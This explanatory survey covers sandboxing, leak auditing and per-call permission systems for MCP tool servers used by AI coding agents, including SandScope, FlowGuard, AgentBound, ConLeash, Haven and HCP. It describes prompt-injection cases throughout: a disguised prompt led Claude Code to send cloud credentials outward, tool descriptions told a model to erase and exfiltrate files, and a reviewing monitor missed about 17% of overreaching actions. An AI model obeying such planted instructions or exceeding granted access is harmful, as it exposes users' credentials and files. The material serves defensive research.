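Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine. Servers inside it were harder to audit, broke when Anthropic updated the machine, and could not reach databases and other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. This is a significant concession for third-party tools, because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs but no longer confines a malicious local server.

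Virtual machines also caused trouble for security teams. Many companies install software that watches for suspicious behavior on employees' computers, and this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but says that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

Most of the failures Anthropic reports were in software it had written itself, while gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine monitors held up. Three reported flaws in Claude Code let a project's configuration run code before the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by delaying that step until the user agrees.

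The model's own judgement is not enough to prevent leaks. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt disguised as a normal task, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside machine in 24 of 25 attempts. The prompt came from the user, so Claude had no obvious reason to distrust it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound network traffic could reliably have prevented the leak.

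### Four sandboxes for coding agents

Most developers will choose an existing sandbox rather than build one. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), an article from the company Kudelski Security, compares four: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. The four work very differently, according to other published accounts.

Nono sandboxes agents using Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) reports that the sandbox's limits last for the life of the process, so nothing can loosen them during a task. A newer feature gives each tool call its own limited authority, because an agent in a strong sandbox can still misuse any key it holds.

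NVIDIA's OpenShell combines Landlock with seccomp. NVIDIA says OpenShell blocks all outgoing connections unless the user's policy permits them. According to Vaughan, the user cannot change the file and process rules after creating the sandbox but can change the network rules while it runs. A user can therefore approve a new destination without restarting the agent.

Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox both use microVMs and can restrict outbound traffic to an allowlist. Prasakis tested them on 23 everyday features, such as sharing files, opening network ports and keeping settings between sessions. Docker Sandboxes provided 19 of them and Microsandbox 12. Docker Sandboxes was the only product tested that listed the internet domains a sandbox had contacted, which is useful to an auditor, and the only one that could store a user's own secrets outside the sandbox. Microsandbox has the advantage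 of being open source.

These scores measure convenience, not resistance to attack. Prasakis also built SideKernel, one of the products tested, which tied with Docker for first place. To limit bias, Prasakis fixed the pass criteria in advance and counted only whether a feature existed, not how easy it was to use.

Direct tests of security are less common. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes a test from September 2026 that placed agents in a mock project containing a file of API keys. The company tried six kinds of attack on nono, on Claude Code's sandbox and on two sandboxes of its own. None of the four blocked every attack, but all did better than no sandbox.

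Based on these accounts, a microVM that logs connections and keeps credentials outside the VM, as Docker's does, seems the better choice for auditing a suspicious tool. Nono or OpenShell would be easier to combine with a monitor that records the tool's file access from outside the sandbox. They also have lower overhead, so a developer who uses a familiar tool every day may reasonably prefer them.

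### What confinement costs

Blocking all network access is safest, but it makes many legitimate tools useless. For example, a web-fetch tool can't retrieve a page, and a repository tool can't load an issue. As a compromise for coding agents, SideKernel has a switch that blocks all connections except those to the service that runs the model. This suits an agent editing local files, but not a tool that must contact another service.

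An auditor can tolerate more failures than a user can, because a refused connection still shows which machine the tool tried to reach. The auditor can then decide whether to allow that destination in a second run. Anthropic recommends trying an unreviewed remote tool on fake data first, somewhere it can do little damage. A local sandbox can't confine the remote server's code, so the main protection is to withhold real data and credentials from it.

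Asking the user about every exception keeps more functions working, but users approve 93% of requests, which suggests that they soon stop reading them. Anthropic has since given Claude Code an automatic mode in which a second model reviews commands. This mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that exceed what the user wanted, so Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox, not instead of one.

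Another option is to confine only the commands an agent runs. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes three prototypes in which existing agents run outside the sandbox and every command runs in a separate Linux environment. That environment can access only the folders and internet addresses the user allows. One prototype uses WebAssembly, another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses a conventional virtual machine, so a user can change the sandbox without changing the agent.

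Inconvenience matters because people can decline to use a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents, of whom 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox and 35 had never tried one. The 33 current and former users complained most often about network connections, having to set up their programs again, and sharing files. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university contacts, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so the figures are only a rough guide and may overstate how many developers use sandboxes.

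## How can an auditor see which outside data reaches the model?

A sandbox limits the damage a tool can do, but a monitor outside the sandbox can't always detect what the tool puts in its responses. Suppose the repository tool from the running example reads its API token and then returns two pages of text. Reading an environment variable takes no system call, because the variables are already in the program's memory, so a monitor that records system calls won't record the read. The auditor could search the response for the token, but would first have to trust an unexamined program with a real secret.

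A safer method is to put a canary, a unique marker value, in the environment variable before the test. If the marker appears in the tool's response, the auditor has a witness, meaning recorded evidence that data from a known source reached a known sink. The method works on programs in any language, with or without source code.

The audit program SandScope is built around this idea. Tan and colleagues released it in January 2026 as MCP-SandboxScan. That version ran tools only under WebAssembly and looked for exact text matches, and its case studies covered three tools. The current version also runs ordinary MCP servers, recognises some re-encoded text, and collects tool descriptions from servers that won't start.

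### What makes a good canary

A canary must be a string that would not appear by chance. If an environment variable holds the word `demo` and the tool returns a project named "demo", the match could be a coincidence. In a small benchmark for the first version, Tan and colleagues found that short values produced false alarms.

Random characters in a canary (a marker string planted in the data) make accidental matches unlikely. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), which presents a set of security tests for agents, ends each canary with six characters drawn at random from 26 letters and 10 digits, giving 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible endings. Each kind of secret in a task also has its own canary, so a match identifies both the task and the secret that leaked. SandScope likewise uses different canaries for environment variables,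 files and call arguments, so a match shows which of these the data came from.

A canary should also resemble the value it replaces. A realistic canary can pass the simple format checks that some programs run on a key before using it, and it makes hostile code less likely to behave differently during a test. SandScope's canaries contain the word "canary", which makes them easy to spot in a log but unlike any real credential. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses strings in the formats of real keys to follow secrets through agents connected to several servers.

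If the auditor replaces the repository tool's token with a canary, even a realistic one, the code-hosting service will reject the login because the canary is not a working credential. Any code that runs only after a successful login will then go untested.

### How SandScope tests a tool

Suppose an auditor uses SandScope on the repository tool, whose `show_settings` function returns the token along with the project's other settings. The test has six stages.

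SandScope first plants markers called canaries. It sets the variable `REPO_TOKEN` to a canary such as `MCP_ENV_CANARY_x7k2p9`, puts a different one in a file the tool can read, and reserves a third for the arguments of calls to the tool. The test doesn't use the real token, so the tool can't leak it.

The next stage is to choose how to run the target. If the tool is available as WebAssembly, or a small adapter can make it run that way, SandScope can run it under WASI. Otherwise, SandScope runs the server as published and communicates with it over standard input and output, as a host would.

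WASI confines the tool, but SandScope's own checks don't limit the authority of an unmodified server. Tan and colleagues therefore advise adding separate operating-system containment when such a server is untrusted. An auditor who skips that step takes the same risk as a user who installs the server without an audit.

The warning applies to most real audits. SandScope mainly ran unmodified servers in the study of public repositories described below. The repository tool is also an ordinary server, so the auditor should run it in a container or virtual machine that holds no real credentials and has restricted network access.

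In the third stage, SandScope starts the server, asks for its list of tools and calls some of them. In the fourth, it records evidence, including the MCP messages, the program's other output and any signs of network use. It also records failed builds, failed starts and timeouts, so an auditor won't mistake a tool that never ran for one that ran and leaked nothing.

The fifth stage extracts the parts of the recorded output that a host might place in the model's context. These include the text of tool results, the fields of structured results, and fields that hold prompts or messages. The stage also records where each part occurred in the response. To reduce accidental matches, it skips very short values and fields that appear to hold only a status or an identifier. It also skips any output that its extraction rules don't cover.

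In the sixth and last stage, SandScope searches the extracted text for the canaries and reports any witnesses. It looks for shorter pieces of each canary as well as the whole, because logs and error messages often reveal only part of a key. It also checks for a few simple re-encodings. If SandScope calls `show_settings`, the result contains the planted value, and the witness might look like this:

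```
source:   environment variable REPO_TOKEN
sink:     text of the show_settings result
matched:  MCP_ENV_CANARY_x7k2p9
method:   exact match
```

A real witness also carries a confidence label. The auditor can check this witness by finding the marker in the recorded response, without trusting SandScope's judgement. The witness shows that the token's value can get from the environment into text that the model may read. It doesn't identify the lines of code responsible, so a developer fixing the leak still has to read the source or use static analysis.

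### Three kinds of evidence

SandScope reports witnesses separately from two other kinds of evidence, egress observations and declared capabilities.

An egress observation is a sign that the tool used the network or tried to, such as a blocked connection or a request that appears in the tool's output. If a malicious repository tool sent the token straight to its author, as in the earlier example, there would be no witness, but a monitor might record the connection. That record would show which machine the tool tried to contact, though not necessarily what it tried to send.

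A declared capability is something a tool's name, description or schema suggests it can do. SandScope reads this information from the running server's `tools/list` reply if it can. If the server won't start, SandScope looks in the source code for the statements that define its tools. It uses README files only as background and doesn't count tools mentioned there. It then gives each tool one or more labels, such as network access, file access or running commands.

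Keeping the three apart makes the report longer but easier to interpret. The scanner mcp-sec-audit combines its matches into a single risk score, so a user has to check the individual matches to learn what produced it. An auditor reading a SandScope report can tell immediately whether a tool returned a secret during a test or only mentions credentials in its description.

### Results on prepared programs

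Tan and colleagues first tested SandScope on 30 small programs whose behaviour they already knew. The programs were written in Go, Python, Rust and TypeScript, and half were MCP servers. Fifteen ran under WebAssembly, three through an adapter, and the other 15 ran as ordinary processes. Some leaked environment variables or files, some repeated content from outside, some imitated malware that contacts its operator, and others were harmless.

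SandScope should have reported a finding for 18 of the programs and nothing for the other 12. It reported 16 of the 18 and raised no false alarms. Three standard measures summarise this result:

- Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct: 16 / (16 + 0) = 1.
- Recall is the share of the expected findings that SandScope reported: 16 / (16 + 2) = 0.889.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 2 × 1 × 0.889 / 1.889 = 0.941.

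The two programs that SandScope missed were imitation malware, one written in Go and the other in Rust. SandScope was expected to find signs of network use, but neither program's output revealed any. It can miss a program whose output doesn't reveal its network use unless a separate monitor watches the program's connections.

It is encouraging that the test produced no false alarms, but 12 harmless programs are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless program in five would still clear all 12 about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). Tan and colleagues also prepared the programs themselves, and real servers vary much more. The test is stronger evidence that the method works across languages and ways of running tools than that it would be 94% accurate on tools from the internet.

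### Results on public repositories

For a more realistic test, Tan and colleagues searched GitHub for MCP projects and removed client libraries, documentation and lists of links from the results. They kept the 100 repositories with the most stars, a rough sign of popularity. SandScope resolved 91 for testing, but only 35 completed a basic session in which SandScope started the server, listed its tools and called at least one.

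| Outcome | Dedicated MCP servers | Other MCP-related repositories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a basic session | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Failed to build | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Failed to start or open a session | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| Call failed or timed out | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 49 | 91 |

Most failures happened before SandScope could look for a canary. Some servers needed credentials or missing software, and in others SandScope couldn't identify which program to start. Two thirds of the dedicated servers completed a session, a much higher share than for the other repositories. Many of those contained examples or libraries in which the server was only one part. Tests with a successful session were fast, taking a median of 3.2 seconds from start to finish and no more than 24.2 seconds in 95% of cases.

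The low completion rate may partly reflect how little repair work SandScope does. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) used a group of AI agents to diagnose failed installations, fix them and try again. Their collection, MCPZoo, contains 64,611 distinct servers. They report that auditors can run and test more than 37,288 of them, and they confirmed that these respond to real MCP messages. A server that responds may still need an account or realistic data before it does anything worth auditing, so repairing installations solves only part of the problem.

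Tan and colleagues then tested the 35 working repositories more thoroughly. SandScope ranked each server's tools by their descriptions, generated simple arguments that fit their schemas, and avoided calls that looked destructive. It planted separate canaries in the environment, files and arguments. Of the 35 repositories, 33 ran again, and 12 of those produced 60 witnesses in total. Nine dedicated servers accounted for 55 of them.

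Twelve out of 33 is 36%, but 12 out of the 91 resolved repositories is 13%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many MCP servers leak data, because the 36% describes popular servers that an automatic tester could run, and the 13% includes every server that failed to run as if it had produced no witness. Tan (2026) presented the same results at an Open Source Security Foundation event in October.

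The declared capabilities covered more of the sample. SandScope found definitions for 1,127 tools in 71 repositories, including 36 that it couldn't run successfully. It gave 886 tools (79%) at least one label that Tan and colleagues consider security-sensitive. The most common labels were network access (500 tools) and browser automation (348). Only 94 tools were labeled as handling credentials and 62 as running commands.

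The 79% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any tool that can read, write or send data, or act on an outside service, and people install most tools to do these things. The labels are more useful for deciding which tools to test first. An auditor with limited time could start with the 62 that run commands.

### Comparing declarations with network use

Tan and colleagues also compared the declared capabilities of the 33 repositories in the deeper test with the network activity that SandScope observed.

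| | Network activity observed | No network activity observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools declare a capability that may use the network | 5 repositories | 14 repositories |
| Tools declare no such capability | 4 repositories | 10 repositories |

Of the 19 repositories whose tools declared a relevant capability, only five showed any network activity. The declarations in the other 14 may still be accurate, because SandScope might have called the wrong tool, supplied an unsuitable argument or lacked the credentials to reach the code that makes connections. Such a test can't show that a server doesn't need network access, and blocking access could break functions that the test never reached.

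One of the four repositories with undeclared activity was the server mentioned earlier that tried to contact an outside machine providing browser support. It also returned text about the computer's local configuration. Tan and colleagues didn't count that text as a witness because nothing in it matched a canary. The text might still have been sensitive, so an auditor should read unusual responses even when SandScope finds no match.

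### When a witness indicates a vulnerability

Two repositories in the deeper test show how different witnesses can be. In one, SandScope called a tool for inspecting the server's environment, and the tool returned the canary from an environment variable. A real key in that variable would have entered text that the model may read. In the other, SandScope put a canary in the argument of a tool that looks up code repositories. No repository had that name, so the tool returned an error message that repeated the canary.

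Both cases meet SandScope's definition of a witness, but the echoed argument is usually harmless. The host already had the argument because it sent the call, and repeating a mistaken name helps the model correct it. The echo could matter if an attacker had supplied the argument, or if another program later treated the error message as trusted text. The witness alone doesn't establish either condition.

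Even the environment canary requires some judgement, because a developer may have installed the inspection tool to read environment variables. The auditor has to decide whether the tool should return all of them or hide those that contain secrets. SandScope shows that the data reached the model, but it has no rule about which data each tool is allowed to return.

MCP-FSD, the system by Huang and colleagues for finding tools that read files outside their proper scope, adds such a rule. Let E be the set of file accesses that a call causes, B the set that the tool's purpose and configuration justify, and R the tool's response. A pair consisting of a call and a file is a witness by their definition if both of these conditions hold:

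- Reading the file is in E but not in B.
- The file's contents appear word for word in R.

SandScope checks the response for planted data, which corresponds to the second condition. MCP-FSD also requires the access to be out of bounds. If a general-purpose file reader returns a file from the folder the user chose, SandScope would report a witness and MCP-FSD would not.

To test both conditions, MCP-FSD plants a fake credential outside the area that the tool should need, then runs three cases:

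1. It makes the hostile call without the test sandbox. The response must reveal the fake credential.
2. It makes a normal call inside a sandbox that permits only the justified accesses. The tool must work, with no denied operations.
3. It repeats the hostile call inside that sandbox. The credential must not appear.

The normal call is needed because a sandbox that broke the tool completely would also prevent the leak. Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 instances with this procedure, using nono as the sandbox. In 136 of them, the evidence was an exact match with the planted credential. In the other 14, it was a different sign, such as changes to files.

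The procedure's first case runs the server without the test sandbox, a risk that SandScope's WASI method avoids. Huang and colleagues used fake credentials on installations they controlled and assumed the server's code was flawed rather than malicious. An auditor who suspects malicious code would need to run all three cases inside a separate outer sandbox.

MCP-FSD also depends on inferring B correctly, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how often it does. It flags legitimate access as a vulnerability if B is too narrow, and can miss a real vulnerability if B is too broad. Li and colleagues avoid some of this uncertainty because they write the tasks themselves. They decide before each test whether the task requires copying a secret, and count those cases separately from cases where the agent could have left the secret out.

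Witnesses that reveal a problem differ in severity. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* assigns a weight to each kind of canary. Database passwords, cloud keys and payment secrets have the highest weights because an attacker could do the most damage with them, and session tokens for messaging services have the lowest. An auditor could use a similar ranking to decide which of SandScope's witnesses to investigate first, but the right weights depend on what each real credential can access.

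### Why a test may find no witness

If a test produces no witness, SandScope found no recognisable piece of a canary in the outputs it examined, but data may still have reached the model in another form. Tan and colleagues tested seven forms in which a planted value might appear in a response. Plain text matching recognised three of them, and SandScope's full detector recognised all seven. The added checks therefore help with partial and simply re-encoded values, but the tests covered only forms the detector was designed to recognise. The detector misses deeper transformations, whether a tool makes them for an ordinary reason or to conceal a leak.

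Checking for more transformations would slow each test and make accidental matches more likely. It could still miss some data, because a program can change data in ways the auditor didn't anticipate. SandScope reports only matches that a person can verify. This makes its positive results easy to defend, but the absence of a match is only weak evidence that the data didn't reach the model.

Often the more basic problem is that the relevant code never ran. Tools may need a valid login, an existing project or several calls in the right order before that code runs, but SandScope generates minimal arguments and avoids destructive operations. Huang and colleagues confirmed one leak involving Anthropic's Git server in which the fake credential appeared only after a second tool call. Testing either call alone would have missed the leak, which Anthropic has since fixed.

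SandScope's deeper test also didn't plant canaries in replies from online services. In the running example, the hostile instruction arrives in such a reply, as the text of an issue that the repository tool downloads. SandScope could find the leaked token but might have no evidence of the instruction that caused the leak. MCPSEC can predict such a data flow from a tool's description, but it doesn't run the tool, so Zhang and colleagues needed separate tests to confirm its predictions.

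A tool can also do harm that doesn't appear in its responses. Huang and colleagues found that a server called mcp-architect could write a file outside its storage folder, and they had to examine the folder to confirm it. A tool could also place a secret in a file that a second tool reads later. If the model carries a secret from one tool's result to another tool's arguments, an auditor who examines either tool alone would miss the transfer.

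An auditor should report a negative result together with the tools called, the arguments used and the sources that contained canaries. "No witness in 40 successful calls to six tools" gives a reader some idea of what the test covered, whereas "no leaks found" could also describe a test in which the server barely started.

### FlowGuard

SandScope's deeper test mostly checks whether planted data comes back. An auditor may also want to know whether a particular kind of attack works, but scanners that look for suspicious text are an unreliable way to find out. Chen and colleagues ran existing scanners on the MCPZoo collection, and the scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also disagreed with each other.

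*FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with MCPZoo, presents a system intended to reduce such errors. In the paper's example, a text-based scanner may report a placeholder that looks like a credential as a leak, whereas a test can show whether the server exposes anything real.

FlowGuard, published in July 2026, starts by examining a tool's text for signs of risk. It then gathers information about the server to narrow down which inputs to try. The test calls it generates fit the tool's schema, because a malformed call might fail before reaching the code being tested. After each call, FlowGuard checks whether the evidence from the run supports the suspected vulnerability, and it uses earlier attempts to improve later ones.

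A tool description that contains hostile instructions is dangerous even if the tool's code does nothing unusual. FlowGuard analyses the meaning of descriptions and returned content for risks in the text itself, and uses runtime evidence for risks that depend on what the program does. Its text analysis goes beyond SandScope's capability labels, which describe what a tool might do but not whether its description is hostile.

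An and colleagues tested FlowGuard on 1,880 runnable cases in five categories of vulnerability. Its F1 score was 0.942 for unsafe file access and 0.879 for command injection, in which an outsider's input makes a tool run a command it shouldn't. FlowGuard cut total scan time by a factor of up to 2.23 compared with existing scanners that also run the server.

FlowGuard's score of 0.942 and SandScope's 0.941 are little help in judging which program is better, because they come from different tests. SandScope was tested on 30 programs, mostly on whether it noticed planted data, while FlowGuard was tested on a much larger benchmark, on whether it identified one type of vulnerability. An F1 score also doesn't distinguish missed vulnerabilities from false alarms. A scanner could score 0.942 by raising no false alarms but missing 11% of the vulnerabilities, or by missing none but having 11% of its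 alarms turn out false. An auditor deciding whether to install a tool would probably worry more about the misses.

FlowGuard's scores are somewhat stronger evidence because of its size advantage, and its reports come closer to what a developer needs to fix a flaw. SandScope is more useful when the auditor has no specific attack in mind and wants to know what a tool passes to the model. On real servers, FlowGuard reported 523 findings across 326 servers, and SandScope reported 60 witnesses in 12 repositories. These counts are not comparable either, because a FlowGuard finding is a suspected vulnerability, while a SandScope witness may be only an echoed argument.

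Actively testing for attacks also makes containment more important. SandScope tries to avoid destructive calls, but a successful command-injection test may run a command on the machine where the server is installed. The auditor should so run FlowGuard's targets in a disposable sandbox, even when the server's author seems trustworthy.

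## How is it decided what each tool may do?

An auditor can discard a test sandbox and everything a tool did in it, but a tool in daily use has to work on real files and contact real services, so someone must decide which ones. The simplest approach is to put every tool in one sandbox with one set of rules, but those rules must then allow everything that any tool needs. In the running example, the repository tool would gain the web-fetch tool's access to the open internet, and the web-fetch tool could read the project's files.

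Fixed rules can also be both too strict and too loose. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, ran a whole tool server inside Anthropic's sandbox. The sandbox blocked a change to a shell settings file that the developer had asked for, because such changes are usually dangerous. In another test, it allowed a tool to send undisclosed usage data to an outside machine.

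Researchers have narrowed the rules either by giving each server its own policy or by deciding whether to allow each call as it happens.

### AgentBound's manifests

AgentBound gives each MCP server a machine-readable manifest that briefly describes the server's purpose and lists the kinds of access it needs, using a fixed vocabulary of capabilities. Tools on the same server share one manifest. Bühler and colleagues intend developers to distribute the manifest with the server.

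Bühler and colleagues built the vocabulary by collecting 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matching the actions involved to the permissions that Android apps request. They compared the result with macOS's permission system, dropped capabilities that only make sense on a phone, merged overlapping ones and added a few that desktop programs need.

| Category | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
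| System | Read or set environment variables, run commands, inspect or control other processes |
| Network | Connect to other machines, accept connections, use Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, reading or changing the clipboard |

A server's developer can't know which folder a user will want to share, so the manifest lists only general capabilities. When the server first runs, the user turns each one into a specific permission, such as read-only access to one folder. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run. Developers can fill in permissions that never change, such as the address of the one online service a server uses, but the user has to approve those that can change, such as folders, at every run.

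AgentBound then starts the unmodified server in a Docker container that has no privileges by default, and adds the approved permissions:

- It mounts only the approved files and folders.
- It sets only the approved environment variables.
- It installs the server's package, looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites, and sets firewall rules that block all other outgoing traffic.

The prototype has fine-grained controls only for files, environment variables and the network. For a device such as a camera, a container can grant full access or none.

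### A file server and a web-fetch server

Consider again the agent that reads source code, looks up a library on the web and writes documentation. It uses two servers, whose manifests list these capabilities:

```
file server:    mcp.ac.filesystem.read, mcp.ac.filesystem.write
fetch server:   mcp.ac.network.client
```

1. The user lets the file server read the code folder and write to the README, and lets the fetch server contact the library's documentation site.
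2. AgentBound mounts the code as read-only and opens the firewall to that one site.
3. An attacker has changed a tool description so that it tells the model to erase each file after reading it and send the contents to the attacker's site.
4. The model obeys, but the file server can't change the code and the fetch server can't contact the attacker.

The defence works even though the attacker has fooled the model. It still leaves the README exposed, because the file server has permission to write there. The firewall filters by IP address, so it can't tell reading a page on an approved site from posting to it. Adam and colleagues describe a similar problem with filtering by domain name, where reading a social media post and publishing one look the same.

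### How accurate are the manifests?

Existing servers have no manifests, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator that writes them from each server's code and documentation. One language model writes five drafts, and a second merges them. They ran it on 296 of the 300 most-starred servers in a public directory. According to the generated manifests, 83% of the servers need to contact other machines, 80% read environment variables, 74% read files and 49% write them. Since so many servers need the same capabilities, most of the protection has to come from limiting each server to the specific folders, variables and sites that the user approves.

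The researchers then opened an issue in each of 96 repositories to ask developers to review the manifests. About 25 developers replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it when the paper appeared. The paper reports that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, which matches 17 of the 21 settled cases. The sample is small, and developers who replied may maintain their projects more carefully than those who didn't.

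Some of the objections were useful. One developer wanted the server to read only the variables it uses. AgentBound already arranges this when it prompts the user for specific permissions. Another developer pointed out that a server had permission to read files although it only called online services.

No developer reported a missing capability, but two of the researchers found some when they wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 individual entries (96%). Many entries were easy, since few servers need a camera or Bluetooth, but the manifests matched completely for 28 of the 48 servers. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generator had left out a capability that the researchers included. Under AgentBound, a server with such a manifest would lose some of its functions.

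### Which attacks did AgentBound block?

Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that tried to steal a private login key. It succeeded without AgentBound. When AgentBound blocked network access, the server could read the key but couldn't send it, and when AgentBound also restricted file access, the server couldn't read it.

The next test used 14 servers from two public collections of attacks. AgentBound blocked eight of the attacks outright, including the supposed Google Maps server that contacts a different address, and missed five. The remaining server combined several attacks, and whether AgentBound stopped it depended on which one the attacker used.

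The missed attacks either used only permitted access or acted only on the model. In one, a clock server's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server, while the clock server itself did nothing unusual. In another, an attacker could send harmful commands to a database that the server had permission to use.

AgentBound added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and 0.29 on Linux. Starting a server took roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, but a server usually starts once per session.

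In these tests, the researchers had written or checked the manifests, and a tester approved the intended permissions. The results are good evidence that AgentBound can enforce a sensible policy, but they don't show whether ordinary users would approve one.

### Can users choose the permissions?

Evidence from Claude Code about relying on user approval is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in the company's May account. In a controlled study, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

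Anthropic published these figures to support Claude Code's automatic mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. AgentBound asks users to approve folders and sites rather than every command, which should produce fewer requests. But a user who approves an entire home folder out of habit loses much of AgentBound's protection.

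Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, can run each local server in a sandbox with its own restrictions. According to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the configuration file can list folders a server may write to, folders it may not read, and internet domains it may contact. This works only on macOS and Linux, and someone has to switch it on for each server. VS Code then approves the server's tool calls automatically, on the grounds that the sandbox controls them. The user therefore sees fewer confirmation prompts, but also has no chance to reject a call that a misconfigured sandbox wrongly allows.

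### From each tool to each call

Even a well-chosen policy for one server covers some calls that the user would approve and some that they would refuse. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that each call should be decided when it is made, by checking whether the user authorised this action for this task as well as whether the agent holds a valid credential.

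*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent use a search tool to find prices in a sales folder. If the user clicks "Always Allow", the agent can later search the entire home folder without asking, because the permission covers the tool with any arguments.

Their program, ConLeash, intercepts each call and describes it by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. An earlier permission covers the call only if it covers all four parts:

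call ⊑ rule ⇔ source(call) ⊑ source(rule) and destination(call) ⊑ destination(rule) and sensitivity(call) ⊆ sensitivity(rule) and effects(call) ⊆ effects(rule)

The symbol ⊑ means "lies within". A search elsewhere in the sales folder passes all four tests, so it runs without asking the user. A search of the home folder fails the first test, so ConLeash asks the user and offers a choice of narrower or broader permissions. ConLeash then turns the answer into a rule for later calls. Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval can override.

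On 984 recorded or constructed sequences of calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of the calls that exceeded the user's permission. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). In a study with 16 participants, 15 preferred it to the alternatives, and participants chose limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones in the comparison system.

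A language model translates each call into the four parts, so a wrong translation can lead to a wrong decision even though fixed rules make the final choice. ConLeash also assumes that servers aren't malicious. It checks the agent's request, but the code that receives the request may do something else.

### Haven and the file writer with hidden metrics

Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, address this gap with an unnamed design, here labelled Haven, which they presented in April 2026. Their example is a tool whose description mentions only that it writes text to a file. In simplified form, the code does more:

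```
def write_file(path, content):
    metrics.send("write_file", len(content))
    save(path, content)
```

The first line of the body sends the size of the text to an outside machine. The user of an open-source project might not care, but a company working on secret code might not want to disclose even that. A policy that checks only the `path` argument would not detect this.

Haven combines static analysis with small sandboxes inside the tool:

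1. The developer runs an analyser on the code. It produces a synopsis, a summary of the tool's effects. For this tool, the synopsis lists writing to a file and sending data based on `content` over the network.
2. The server sends the synopsis to the user's client when the two connect.
3. Before each call, the client compares the synopsis with the user's current policy. In the example, the policy allows file writes only inside the workspace, and forbids network use when the code is sensitive.
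4. If the client allows the call, it sends a policy for that call along with the arguments.
5. A sandbox around the `save` operation checks the actual path and refuses to write anywhere else.

The original tool fails at the third step on every project. Static analysis can't determine which path a future call will contain, so the client must treat the tool as able to write anywhere. The developer fixes this by putting `save` inside a sandbox. The analyser then checks that the code uses the sandbox and can't alter the policy it receives. The metrics line remains outside any sandbox, so the client still rejects the tool on sensitive code but can allow it on an open-source project.

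This precision depends on developers changing their tools and running the analyser, which a developer who hid the metrics on purpose has little reason to do. The client also needs to know that the server is running the code that the developer analysed. Adam and colleagues say Haven's full design needs remote attestation for this, in which special hardware proves to another machine what program is running. Their prototype does not include attestation and consists only of the analyser, a sandbox library and a modified client.

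The test is very preliminary, with one server, written in Rust, and three tasks, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable version. Haven was right in all six cases, static analysis alone in five, and a fixed sandbox in three, the same as no protection. The researchers added the hidden metrics themselves and supplied the correct policy for each task, so the test shows that Haven can enforce a good policy but doesn't show that anyone can produce one in practice. Most MCP servers are in Python or JavaScript, where the analysis is harder and would probably reject more harmless calls.

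### Which facts should be checked before a call?

The central idea of *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) is a grant, a record that allows a particular user or agent to perform particular operations on a particular resource. Liu also proposes eight security invariants, which are conditions that should hold for every call, and a benchmark to test them. Liu published the benchmark in June 2026 and later expanded it.

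Suppose the repository tool receives a request to change a file in a project. Liu's experimental runtime, HCP, checks the following facts:

1. It identifies the principal, meaning the user or agent making the request.
2. It asks the tool which resource the request really refers to, because the name in the arguments could be misleading.
3. It looks for a grant that matches the principal, operation and resource, and that nobody has revoked and that hasn't expired.
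4. If the operation is high-risk, it also requires the user's approval. Approval can't replace a missing grant.

HCP records each decision to allow or refuse a call. It stores results under the principal's name and checks both the source and destination before passing a stored result to another tool. The remaining invariants prevent tool descriptions from granting permission and require HCP to reject messages that don't fit the protocol or session.

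The current benchmark has 18 attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. Liu compared HCP with weaker protections and with a separate program that makes the same checks at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, of 18 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 25 |
| Description, identity and protocol checks, with scripted approvals | 11 | 24 |
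| The same checks, with every high-risk request declined | 3, with 1 inconclusive | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
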